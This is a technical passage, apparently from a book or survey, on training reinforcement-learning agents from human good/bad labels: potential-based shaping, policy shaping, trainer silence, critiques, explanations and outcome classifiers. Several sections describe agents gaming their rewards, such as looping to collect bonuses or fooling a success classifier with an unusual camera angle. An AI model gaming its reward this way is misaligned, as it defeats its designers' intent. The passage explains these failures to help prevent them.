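More seriously, the bonus itself could distract the agent from the game early in training and get it stuck in a cycle, just as the corridor agent paces when good is worth 1 and bad is worth 0. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty that cancelled the bonus whenever the screen barely changed between steps. They report that this worked well, but the designer has to choose how much change is enough, and the penalty wouldn't catch a cycle in which the screen keeps changing. They suggest that a potential-based bonus could solve the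 problem properly.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm had met the same problem in 1998 while training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it a bonus for making progress, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer first gives every state a number, its potential Φ(*s*). The bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is then

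*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γ Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Ng and colleagues proved that adding this bonus to the environment's reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. They also proved that no other form of bonus does this in every environment, though others may do so if the designer knows more about the task.

The proof adds up the discounted bonuses along a path through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on:

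[γ Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ [γ Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ² [γ Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels out, leaving only −Φ(*s*₀). The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy gets the same total bonus.

Suppose the corridor now gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the discount factor is 0.9, and each cell's potential is minus the number of steps left. The first step forward earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, and the next two earn 1.1 and 1. After discounting, the total bonus is 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3. An agent that paces forever between the first two cells alternately earns 1.2 and −0.7, for a discounted total of (1.2 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.81) = 3. Since both behaviors earn the same total bonus, the agent does better by walking to the goal, where it also collects the reward of 1.

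When an episode ends, nothing cancels the last potential, so *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recommends setting it to 0 at every ending. Suppose the designer instead measures distance to a wall two cells beyond the goal, so that the potential rises from −5 at the start to −2 at the goal. Walking to the goal then earns 5 − 0.729 × 2 = 3.54 in bonuses and 0.81 for reaching it, or 4.35 in total. The agent paces instead because pacing earns 5.

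The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn faster. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that an agent given these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potentials as its action values. A potential is in effect a first guess about how good each state is, and a poor guess can slow learning.

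The guarantee is useful only if the environment's reward describes what people want. Suppose a driving game awards points for speed and a trainer marks rude overtaking as bad. With a potential-based bonus, those labels can't change which policy is best, so the trainer can't use them to correct the game's scoring.

### Why a label on an action isn't a potential

A potential is defined on states, so a potential-based bonus can't always reflect a label on an action. If two actions lead from the same state to the same next state, they get the same bonus, even if the trainer approves of only one. Without discounting, an action that leaves the state unchanged, such as waiting, gets no bonus even if the trainer praises it.

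*Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), extends potentials to state-action pairs. The bonus becomes γ Φ(*s*′, *a*′) − Φ(*s*, *a*), where *a*′ is the agent's next action. Giving good actions a potential of 1 and bad ones 0 has the opposite of the intended effect, as Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) point out in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. If only one action has a potential of 1, taking it earns 0 − 1 = −1. In the corridor, a forward step followed by another forward step earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, while a backward step followed by a forward step earns 0.9. To undo this, the agent has to add Φ(*s*, *a*) back to the action's value whenever it chooses an action.

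Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted a potential whose bonus would match the trainer's advice. Let *R*(*s*, *a*) be the reward that a designer would have given for the labels. Alongside its ordinary action values, the agent learns a second set, Φ, from the same rewards with their signs reversed. Once the agent has learned them, they satisfy, on average,

Φ(*s*, *a*) = −*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Φ(*s*′, *a*′),

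which rearranges to

γ Φ(*s*′, *a*′) − Φ(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*).

The left side is a potential-based bonus, and the right side is the label reward. These potentials change during training, but Devlin and Kudenko had proved in 2012 that the theorem can still hold for changing potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that if every potential started at 0, the agent wouldn't have to add anything back when choosing an action.

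They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the opposite corner from the start. A simple rule, standing in for a trainer, rewarded every move right or down. Agents that received this reward as an ordinary bonus found a loop and got worse as training went on. Agents with the converted bonus learned faster than agents with no advice. In a later demonstration, *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues let people advise an agent while it learned to play a Mario game.

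This result is suspect because if the converted bonus equals the label reward on average, it should eventually create the same loops. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) found the mistake. The potential that remains after the others cancel is the one at the moment the agent chooses its action, not the one at the start of training. The agent therefore has to add back the current Φ(*s*, *a*), which stops being 0 as soon as learning begins.

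Behboudian and colleagues showed this on a 2-by-2 grid with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents using the corrected method settled on the best route, while agents using the original method never did, even with extra exploration. But when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, agents using the corrected method learned more slowly than agents with no advice.

They explain that the potentials have changed by the time the agent adds them back. Suppose a praised action had a potential of −1 when the agent last updated its value, so the bonuses had raised that value by 1. Further praise has since lowered the potential to −1.5. When the agent adds this new potential back, the action ends up 0.5 below its true value, so the praise makes the agent less likely to choose that action.

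*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns more generally that if a potential depends on what the agent has learned so far, the theorem for changing potentials doesn't guarantee that the best policy in the original task stays the same. In agents that store past steps and learn from them again, as FRESH agents do, the terms also no longer cancel if the program combines the old potential of the first state with a new potential for the second.

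Behboudian and colleagues instead proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which keeps advice out of the reward. The agent learns one set of action values from the environment and another from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the two. The weight on the advice falls from 1 to 0 over a fixed number of episodes. PIES agents found the best route despite the bad adviser, and they learned faster than unadvised agents when the advice was good.

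In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues faded out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, but a designer seldom knows beforehand whether the advice is good. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a fixed schedule can waste effort on bad advice and drop good advice too soon.

### Eight ways to combine a label model with a reward

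Knox and Stone had tried a similar idea ten years earlier as one of eight ways to combine a TAMER model with an environment's reward. They used Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of -1 until the car reaches the top. The feedback models came from two of the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents in the earlier study, an about-average trainer and the best one. Each agent learned with Sarsa for 500 episodes using one of the models. In three of the methods, the model's influence shrank by 2% after every episode, halving about every 34 episodes.

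The table compares the total reward over all 500 episodes with the best result for Sarsa alone.

| How the agent uses the predicted label | Fades out? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adds it to the reward | Yes | Better |
| 2. Treats it as an extra feature of the situation | No | Worse |
| 3. Uses it as the starting action values | No | No consistent gain |
| 4. Adds it to the action values, for choosing and for learning | No | Better |
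| 5. Gets an extra action, "do what TAMER would do" | No | Better with the best trainer, much worse with the average one |
| 6. Adds it to the action values only when choosing | Yes | Best |
| 7. Sometimes lets TAMER choose the action | Yes | Second best |
| 8. Turns it into a potential-based bonus | No | Little effect |

The most successful method lets the labels influence what the agent tries, while the agent learns the value of each action only from the environment. A wrong label may make the agent try a bad action, but it can't change the reward the environment gives for that action. Method 7 is a cruder version of this, because at each step either TAMER or the agent has complete control.

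Method 8 is the only potential-based one. Knox and Stone set each state's potential to the highest label the model predicted for any action there, which discards the information about which action the trainer preferred. They took the method's weak effect as a sign that labels mostly compare actions within a state and give little information about which states are better. However, the trainers had been teaching TAMER agents, which don't use comparisons between states, and may have adapted to that.

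The experiment doesn't show that adding labels to the reward is a bad idea. Method 1 did well, and was the only method that consistently improved the agent's final performance when all action values started at 0. All three methods that fade out the labels' influence beat Sarsa, and the worst methods didn't fade it, so the fading may have mattered as much as where the labels entered. Knox and Stone didn't test the same method with and without fading. They also used only one task, and reported each method's results only for the best of several settings.

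The starting values made a surprisingly large difference. Sarsa alone did best when they were 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. The combined methods usually did better when the values started at about −120. When values start at 0, trying an action can only lower its value. The agent tried the trainer's recommended actions first, so they soon looked worse than actions it had never tried.

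### Labels as evidence about the right action

Method 6 still adds a predicted label to an action value, so the designer has to decide how large the added amount should be. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) avoids this by treating each label as evidence about whether the action is right.

Let *C* be the probability that a label is correct, and let *D* be the number of good labels on an action minus the number of bad ones. Before any labels, the action is as likely to be right as wrong. Each good label then multiplies the odds that it is right by *C* / (1 − *C*), and each bad label divides them by the same amount. The result is

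P(right) = *C*^*D* / (*C*^*D* + (1 − *C*)^*D*).

With *C* = 0.8 and *D* = 2, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. A single good label gives 0.8 and a single bad one gives 0.2. If *C* is 0.5, the labels are random and the probability stays at 0.5.

Only the difference between the number of good and bad labels matters. An action with ten good labels and eight bad ones gets 0.94, the same as an action with two good labels and no bad ones. A model fitted by squared error would instead predict 0.11 for the first action and 1 for the second.

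The formula applies to each action separately, so several actions in a state can be right. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the trainer had only one right action in mind, an assumption also used in FRESH. Each action then gets a weight of (*C* / (1 − *C*))^*D*, and the agent divides each weight by the total to get the probability that the action is right. With four actions, *C* = 0.8, and a surplus of 2 for one action and 0 for the others, that action's probability is 16 / (16 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.84.

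The agent also estimates from the environment's reward how likely each action is to be best. It multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are two actions, and the labels give the first a probability of 0.94 while the agent's own experience gives it only 0.3. The combined probability is

0.3 × 0.94 / (0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.06) = 0.87.

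If further experience lowers the agent's own estimate to 0.001, the combined probability falls to about 0.02. The agent can therefore overrule a mistaken trainer without a fading schedule, as long as it judges its own uncertainty well. Griffith and colleagues found that their learning algorithm became too confident too quickly, and had to tune a separate setting by hand to correct this.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected that counting right and wrong labels still turns them into values. This is partly true, because with *C* at 0.8, the formula for one right action is the same as giving each action a score of 1.39 × *D* and choosing at random, with higher scores more likely to be picked. But the agent never adds these scores up over time, so it can't earn more by repeating a loop of actions. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi class the method as guiding exploration rather than changing the policy because,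 they say, such programs generally stop considering an action after a "bad" label. Griffith and colleagues' formula only makes the action less likely, and a later good label can make it more likely again.

The formula also assumes that labelling errors are independent of one another. A trainer who misunderstands a situation will probably mislabel it the same way every time. With *C* at 0.8, ten identical mistakes would give odds of about a million to one in favour of the wrong action.

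### How policy shaping compares with reward shaping

Griffith and colleagues compared policy shaping with methods 6 and 7 and with adding labels to the reward, using small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. A program supplied the labels. In one test the program labelled every action correctly, and in another it labelled half the actions and got 80% of those labels right. The table shows the gain over 300 games, where 0 means no better than learning without labels and 1 is the highest possible score.

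| Method | Pac-Man, perfect labels | Frogger, perfect labels | Pac-Man, half labelled, 80% right | Frogger, half labelled, 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Labels added when choosing (method 6) | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Labels sometimes choose (method 7) | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Labels added to reward | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Policy shaping was clearly best with perfect labels, but with imperfect ones it was best only in Frogger. Reward shaping scored low in Frogger partly because the bonus was small. The agent could get stuck in an endless loop when a good label was worth more than 1, so Griffith and colleagues kept the bonus at 1 in a game that gives 500 for winning. They could use 100 in Pac-Man because the agent moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares only until the ghost came close and forced it to move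 on.

Policy shaping had another advantage in these tests because the agent knew the true value of *C*. The other methods each had three settings, which Griffith and colleagues tuned for perfect labels and then left unchanged. They found that a large label value helped method 6 when 80% of labels were right, but badly slowed learning in Pac-Man when only 55% were. In a larger version of Frogger, the other methods had almost no effect with the old settings, while policy shaping still helped.

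Griffith and colleagues also gave the agent wrong values of *C* when the true value was 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent lost most of the benefit of the labels. With an estimate of 1, it learned faster in both games, though the researchers warn that overestimating *C* can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. With an estimate of 1, a single mistaken "bad" is enough to rule out a good action.

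In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with labels from 26 volunteers. Each volunteer watched recorded games in which Pac-Man paused after every move, and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Cederborg and colleagues set *C* to 0.7 for everyone. They then trained agents for 1,000 games on each person's labels and compared them with agents trained on labels from a program that knew one winning strategy.

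| Source of labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The people's labels helped at least twice as much as the program's, which Cederborg and colleagues hadn't expected. The program had marked some good moves bad because they belonged to a different winning strategy, whereas people could approve of several strategies. This is a reason to doubt the assumption that each state has only one best action, which FRESH and the experiments by Griffith and colleagues both rely on. Cederborg and colleagues used the version of the formula that evaluates each action separately.

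They did not train agents with reward shaping on the same labels, so their results can't show which method makes better use of human feedback. Knox and Stone used people's labels and found that biasing the agent's choices worked better than adding to its reward, but their study came before policy shaping.

These versions of policy shaping also count labels separately for each state, which is impossible when the agent hardly ever sees the same state twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that predicts whether an action is right while allowing for mistakes in the labels. Averaged over a range of settings, their method matched or beat the methods they compared it with, but they tested it only in simulation.

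## When few actions are labelled

A person watching an agent labels only a small part of what it does, and an agent that keeps practising after its trainer has left gets no labels. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an older name for learning under these conditions, semi-supervised reinforcement learning. They say one advantage of fitted reward models is that the agent can use unlabelled episodes to explore and improve. How much it improves depends on what the reward model predicts for unlabelled actions.

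### Wrong guesses, and an agent that finds them

When the trainer labels few actions, two kinds of gap remain. Some states have no labels, so the model has to estimate rewards there from states with similar features. In other states, the trainer has labelled one or two actions, but the agent has never tried the rest. Suppose the corridor trainer has labelled only forward and back. If the model predicts a reward near 1 for waiting, a far-sighted agent may stand still forever, although the trainer never praised waiting.

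Even if the guesses are too low as often as they are too high, the agent picks the action with the highest one, which is likely to be too high. Suppose the correct prediction for each of 20 placements in Tetris is 0, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 20 predictions average about 0, but the highest will typically be about 0.9. With 100 placements and an equally accurate model, the highest would be about 1.25, because the agent has more errors to choose from.

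While a trainer is watching, overestimates tend to get corrected, because the agent takes the overrated action and the trainer marks it bad. Underestimates can last much longer, because the trainer can't praise an action the agent avoids. Once the trainer leaves, both kinds of error stay in the model.

Some of the programs described earlier limit the damage. Nexi's model predicted values close to zero in unfamiliar situations, and FRESH withheld its bonus when the outputs of its network's branches differed too much. But safeguards like these add no information about the unlabelled actions.

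### What a silent trainer means

Steps where the trainer pressed nothing are one source of extra information. TAMER skips these steps, and Cobot treated them as a reward of zero. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that both approaches lose information, because many trainers have habits about when they stay silent. If a dog trainer gives treats for correct behaviour and never scolds, the dog can infer from a withheld treat that it did something wrong.

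Their model describes a trainer by three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action they consider right, and stays silent with probability μ₋ after one they consider wrong. So

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε) μ₊ + ε μ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = ε μ₊ + (1 − ε) μ₋.

Suppose a trainer stays silent after 70% of the actions they judge good and 10% of those they judge bad. If they never misjudge an action, silence is 7-to-1 evidence that the action was good. If they misjudge one action in ten, the probability of silence is 0.64 after a good action and 0.16 after a bad one, so the evidence falls to 4-to-1. An explicit "good" from this error-prone trainer would be 9-to-1 evidence, so their silence still carries a good deal of information.

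| Trainer's habit | Silent after good | Silent after bad | What silence suggests, with 10% misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to nearly everything | 10% | 10% | Nothing |
| Mostly punishes | 70% | 10% | Good, 4 to 1 |
| Mostly rewards | 10% | 90% | Bad, 4.6 to 1 |

The algorithm, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), starts by treating every action in a state as equally likely to be the right one. After each step it multiplies each action's probability by how likely the trainer's response would be if that action were right, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With four actions, one silence from the trainer who mostly punishes raises the probability of the action taken from 0.25 to 0.57, and a second silence raises it to 0.84.

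SABL needs to know the trainer's habits in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers them. Once explicit labels have made the right action clear in some states, the program can look at how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong actions there. It then picks the action with the highest score in each state, where the score is

*k* × (good labels − bad labels) + *m* × silences.

The weight *k* is positive. The weight *m* is positive if silence seems to mean approval, negative if disapproval, and 0 if nothing. When *m* is 0, the program ranks actions by the same surplus of good labels that policy shaping uses.

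### Testing the model on people

Loftin and colleagues asked people online to train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. Rats appeared at 12 points around the edge, and the dog could run in four directions. In the first study, dogs using SABL learned the right response to all 12 in 53% of sessions. The figure was 17% for a program that averaged the labels and ignored silence, like TAMER, and 19% for one that counted silence as 0, like Cobot.

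The first study isn't evidence about silence, however, because its version of SABL also ignored silence, assuming that trainers were equally likely to be silent after right and wrong actions. It also counted only the last response to each move, so a trainer could correct a mistake immediately, while the other two programs added up every press. This difference may explain part of the gap.

The second study is the better test because it compared SABL with I-SABL. Twenty-six people finished training at least one dog. I-SABL dogs learned all 12 responses in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL dogs. Most of these people had trained real dogs, though. They began about three quarters of their sessions by rewarding correct moves and mostly ignoring wrong ones, so their silence was an unusually good sign that a move was wrong.

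Loftin and colleagues also recruited paid online workers, who responded more evenly. In 446 of the 519 sessions they analysed, the worker responded to more than half of the right moves and more than half of the wrong ones. I-SABL would probably gain less from these workers. Trainers who mostly punish, like the one in the 7-to-1 example, are rare and appeared in only 6 of the 227 sessions in the two volunteer studies.

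An agent on a 15-by-15 grid had to work out which of 192 possible tasks a simulated trainer was teaching it. The table gives the average number of steps and explicit labels the agent needed to identify the right task.

| Simulated trainer | How the agent treats silence | Steps | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | Ignores it | 153 | 71 |
| Mostly rewards | Infers its meaning | 69 | 54 |
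| Mostly punishes | Ignores it | 191 | 37 |
| Mostly punishes | Infers its meaning | 76 | 15 |

Fifteen labels are enough in the last row because a trainer who mostly punishes gives fewer labels as the agent improves, and the agent also learns from the trainer's silence. The trainer still has to watch all 76 steps. When Loftin and colleagues made SABL assume the opposite of the trainer's real habit, it failed to find the task in most runs, so misreading silence is much worse than ignoring it. These trainers also followed the model exactly, which people don't. In the first volunteer study, trainers switched from mostly rewarding to responding evenly in 6.9% of sessions. One participant described ignoring mistakes while the dog was "new" and punishing them later. That person's silence meant "wrong" at first and something closer to "fine" by the end, but I-SABL assumes that a trainer's habit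 stays the same.

### Why silence can mean "good" and still be a bad sign

Cederborg and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of what one would expect from the dog trainers' habits. Their 26 volunteers gave no label after 30% of Pac-Man's moves, and agents scored higher on both boards when the program counted those unlabelled moves as good. This held even for volunteers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

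The recordings may explain this. The experimenters had played the games themselves, so most of the recorded moves were sensible. Cederborg and colleagues found that marking every recorded move good worked better than marking every one bad. Suppose 90% of the moves are good, and a volunteer is silent after 25% of good moves and 75% of bad ones. Silence is then three times as likely after a bad move as after a good one, so it lowers the odds that a move was good from 9-to-1 to 3-to-1, and most unmarked moves are still good. SABL would not account for this, because it starts by assuming that every action in a state is equally likely to be right. A better program would combine the trainer's habits with an estimate of how often the moves are good.

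Telling people what their silence would mean did not improve the agents' average scores. When volunteers were told that silence would count as good, the averages fell from 462 to 447 on one board and from 413 to 371 on the other. When they were told that it would count as bad, the averages were almost unchanged, at 459 and 410. The "silence is good" instructions also asked people to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, which may have led them to label adequate moves "bad". Both groups had already done a round of labelling without the new instructions, but tiredness is unlikely to explain the lower scores, because only one group did noticeably worse.

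A designer can also decide in advance what silence means. In *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, Verma and Acar gave their observer only a reward key. Each press added 1 to the game's own reward when two agents cooperated to shoot down a spaceship, and silence added nothing. The observer gave feedback during the first 60 of 150 games. Agents that received some feedback earned more than agents that received none, and agents that received more feedback earned the most.

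*Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) took the opposite approach with a robot arm that acts 20 times a second. Every step counts as good until the teacher presses a button, and then every step counts as 0 until they press it again. A three-second mistake takes two presses to mark and produces 60 labels. The program makes good steps more likely and ignores those marked 0, so it never learns to avoid specific actions. Teachers could also steer the arm when a mistake was easy to fix, and training began from ten demonstrations. With this help, a real arm learned its tasks from camera images in under an hour. A teacher who looks away risks approving everything the arm does in the meantime.

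### Marking stretches of a path

A few marks can also label every action on a path that the agent has already planned. In Cui and Niekum's *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, the program shows a person the whole path. The person marks the points where it turns from good to bad or back, and says which stretches are good. In their tests, a path of eight steps needed two marks on average and gave the program eight labels. The person also sees each action in context.

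The program, ARC, doesn't fit a single reward function. It keeps a large sample of possible ones, and favours those that explain the labels best. Under each reward function, the probability that action *a* is right in state *s* is

P(right) = e^(α*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ e^(α*Q*(*s*, *a*′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions available there and α measures confidence in the person's labels. The probability that the person marks the action bad is 1 minus this. A "bad" label therefore counts against every reward function under which the action would have been best.

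The sample also helps ARC choose which path to show. If every plausible reward function predicts the same label for a step, there is no point in asking about that step. Suppose labels are reliable and two reward functions remain, one that makes a step right and one that makes it wrong. If the two are equally likely, the label gives one bit of information. If one already has a probability of 99%, the label gives only 0.08 bits on average. For each possible label, ARC estimates how much it would change the probabilities of the reward functions, and weights that change by the label's probability.

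ARC draws reward functions from its sample, works out a good path for each, and shows the person the most informative path. Checking every possible path would take too long, and a path built step by step for maximum information might go back and forth in ways nobody could judge. ARC gives later steps in a path less weight because its estimates for them depend on guesses about the earlier labels.

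Cui and Niekum tested ARC on 100 random grids of 64 cells, with up to 48 features determining the reward. ARC learned much faster than a program that showed random paths. A rival method, which asked for the correct action in the eight states where it was most uncertain, learned more from each round at first. By the twelfth round, ARC had nearly caught up, and it was slightly ahead on the simpler grids. ARC did better per unit of effort throughout.

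The last result depends on how Cui and Niekum counted effort. They treated one mark on a path as equal to one demonstrated action, and left out the effort of watching the path and judging all eight steps. A program that knew the correct answers did all the labelling. People might place the marks a step early or late, or disagree about where a stretch turns bad. ARC also has to solve the whole task again for every reward function it considers, which limits it to small problems.

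A robot might choose the kind of question to ask as well as its content. Callaghan (2024) studied a learner that can request demonstrations, corrections, comparisons or good-or-bad labels, and picks the type it predicts will be most informative.

### Adding the reason for a label

When a trainer marks braking as good, the label doesn't show whether the reason was the stop sign or the parked car beside it. The model may link the approval to the car and then misjudge braking at every junction without a parked car. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes EXPAND, a program that lets the trainer draw boxes around the parts of the picture that matter. Object-detection software proposes the boxes and tracks them from frame to frame, so the trainer mostly removes the irrelevant ones.

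EXPAND then makes several copies of the picture, blurs everything outside the boxes by a different amount in each, and gives each copy the original label. It also penalises the network if its action values differ between the original and a blurred copy. One label thus covers several states that differ only in details the trainer considers irrelevant, which partly makes up for the lack of labels on other states.

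EXPAND applies labels directly to the action values the agent is learning from the game's score. If the trainer marks an action good, it should have the highest value in that state, and the loss is the amount by which it falls short. If braking has a value of 5 and accelerating 6, labelling braking good gives a loss of 1. If the trainer marks the highest-valued action bad, its value should be below that of the best alternative by a set margin. With a margin of 0.5, labelling accelerating bad gives a loss of 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. Guan and colleagues thus treat a label as a judgement of whether the action is correct.

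EXPAND first replaced the human trainer with networks that could already play the games, and used hand-written rules to draw the boxes. Such labels take no human time but require a program that has already mastered the task. EXPAND needed about 35% fewer labels than methods without explanations to play nearly perfectly in Pong and a simple taxi game. In the driving game Enduro, it reached a score of 60 after 80,000 steps, while a method based on TAMER needed 120,000 steps. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the explanations made no difference.

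In other runs, the program blurred or cropped pictures without using any boxes. This didn't help, and in some games it made the agent worse, so the benefit came from the trainer's reasons and not just from more copies. But a program that used these reasons to penalise the network for attending to different parts of the picture than the trainer did failed to learn any of the five games.

Guan and colleagues also tried EXPAND with human trainers in Enduro, for at most 30 minutes a run. Trainers who gave only labels produced 2,405 labels on average, and those who also gave explanations produced 2,026. Each response labelled every frame shown between 0.2 and 2 seconds earlier, which probably explains why trainers averaged more than one label a second. The agents trained with explanations did significantly better despite having 16% fewer labels. This is encouraging but thin evidence, since there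 were only three runs of each method on one game, and the explanations relied heavily on software that found the cars and lanes.

### Labelling only the outcome

Another way to use fewer labels is to judge whether the task is done instead of judging each action. The user supplies pictures of success, such as a book standing on a shelf, and a classifier learns to estimate the probability *p* that a new picture shows success. The agent's reward is ln *p*, which is close to 0 when *p* is close to 1 and −4.6 when *p* is 0.01.

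This reward is easy to exploit. A robot arm might hold the book in front of the camera at an angle that the classifier has never seen and mistakes for success. Preventing this in advance would take examples of failure from every part of the task. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE), use the agent's own behaviour as the examples of failure instead. VICE repeats three steps: the agent acts, the classifier learns to distinguish the user's examples of success from what the agent just did, and the agent trains on the updated reward. If the agent finds a picture that fools the classifier, the classifier trains on that picture as a failure in the next round.

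Real successes by the agent join the failures too. VICE allows for this by building the agent's own policy into the classifier, whose output is

*D* = *p* / (*p* + π),

where π is the probability that the agent would take the action. If the agent succeeds by an action it takes 90% of the time, the classifier can output 0.5, meaning that it can't tell the agent's behaviour from the user's examples, while *p* stays at 0.9. The agent trains on *p*, so its success doesn't spoil its reward.

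Fu and colleagues also offer a way of adding up rewards that rules out the endless loops seen earlier. If the user wants success to happen at least once, the agent can maximise the probability of that,

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃) …,

which can never exceed 1 however long the agent continues. But mistakes by the classifier can still accumulate. If it gives a worthless state a 10% chance of being a success, an agent that stays there for 30 steps gets a total of 0.96, as good as one clear success.

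In simulated control tasks, VICE did substantially better than learning from a reward given only on success. It needs no labels during training but many examples beforehand. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, say that when the agent works from images, VICE needs around 50,000 examples and millions of steps of practice.

Singh and colleagues reduced both numbers enough to train a real robot. Their robot starts with a modest set of success pictures. At fixed intervals, it shows the user one picture from its recent practice, and the user labels the picture as a success or not. A run uses 25 to 75 of these labels, out of tens of thousands of steps. With one to four hours of practice, the robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over an object and place a book on a shelf. Their combined method also treats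 the robot's unlabelled pictures as failures, as in VICE.

The robot always asks about the picture with the highest predicted probability of success. Singh and colleagues also tried the usual rule in this kind of learning, which is to ask about the picture the classifier is least sure of, but it worked less well. If the classifier gives one picture a probability of 0.5 and another 0.97, it is less certain about the first, but the robot is heading for the second. If the second does not really show success, a single "no" removes a false goal.

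ARC chooses its questions by uncertainty and still does well, but only because all of its candidate paths are good under some plausible reward function. In one of Cui and Niekum's tasks, its second and third questions were concentrated around the areas of highest reward. Both methods collect labels in places the agent is likely to go.

Asking only about likely successes doesn't correct scores that are too low. If the robot places the book correctly but in a way unlike any of the examples, the classifier may give the picture a low score, so the user never sees it. Singh and colleagues accept this because real successes are rare early in training and false successes do more harm than missed ones. Outcome labels also don't show the robot how to reach the goal, so it needs to look further ahead than a TAMER agent does. The user will still answer "yes" if the robot knocks a cup off the table on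 the way to the shelf, outside the camera's view.

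## When labels are wrong

A user who can't see that a robot knocked over a cup will wrongly approve that run, and will approve the next run like it too. Other mistakes are random, such as when a trainer's finger slips or they look away for a moment. Random mistakes are easier to deal with, because their effect on the average label follows a simple formula.

### What random errors do to the average label

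Suppose a trainer labels good actions +1 and bad ones −1. They mark a good action bad by mistake with probability *e*, and a bad action good with probability *f*. A good action then gets an average label of (1 − *e*) − *e* = 1 − 2*e*, and a bad one gets *f* − (1 − *f*) = 2*f* − 1. One formula covers both:

average label = (1 − *e* − *f*) × true label + (*f* − *e*).

If the two rates are equal, the last term disappears and the errors only shrink the labels. Unequal rates also add the same amount to every label. The table shows the effect in the corridor at a discount factor of 0.9, for a reward model that has learned the average labels.

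| Trainer | *e* | *f* | Good averages | Bad averages | Pacing from the start earns | Walking to the goal earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.53 | 2.71 |
| Even-handed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.32 | 1.63 |
| Lenient | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 2.32 | 2.17 |
| Strict | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −1.68 | 1.08 |

If half the agent's actions are good, the even-handed, lenient and strict trainers all label 80% of actions correctly. But the lenient trainer's agent never reaches the goal, even though the designer chose rewards of 1 and −1 to prevent pacing.

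Much less leniency can be enough to make pacing in front of the goal worthwhile. If the trainer always praises forward steps, this happens once *f*, the share of backward steps mistakenly labeled "good", exceeds about 0.145. At a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is about 0.015, or three mistaken labels in 200 backward steps.

The added amount makes no difference to a short-sighted agent such as TAMER. Good actions still score higher than bad ones on average as long as *e* + *f* is below 1. At exactly 1 the labels carry no information, and above 1 bad actions score higher.

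### Undoing the errors

A designer who knows both rates can solve the formula for the true label:

corrected label = (observed label − (*f* − *e*)) / (1 − *e* − *f*).

For the lenient trainer, "good" becomes (1 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.33 and "bad" becomes (−1 − 0.2) / 0.6 = −2. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.33 − 0.1 × 2 = 1 for a good action and 0.3 × 1.33 − 0.7 × 2 = −1 for a bad one, so the agent walks to the goal.

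The correction makes each label noisier. With the lenient trainer, the average of 100 corrected labels on a good action is typically off by about 0.1. If *e* were 0.4 and *f* were 0.5, a "good" label would become 9 and a "bad" label −11, and it would take about 9,600 labels to reach the same accuracy.

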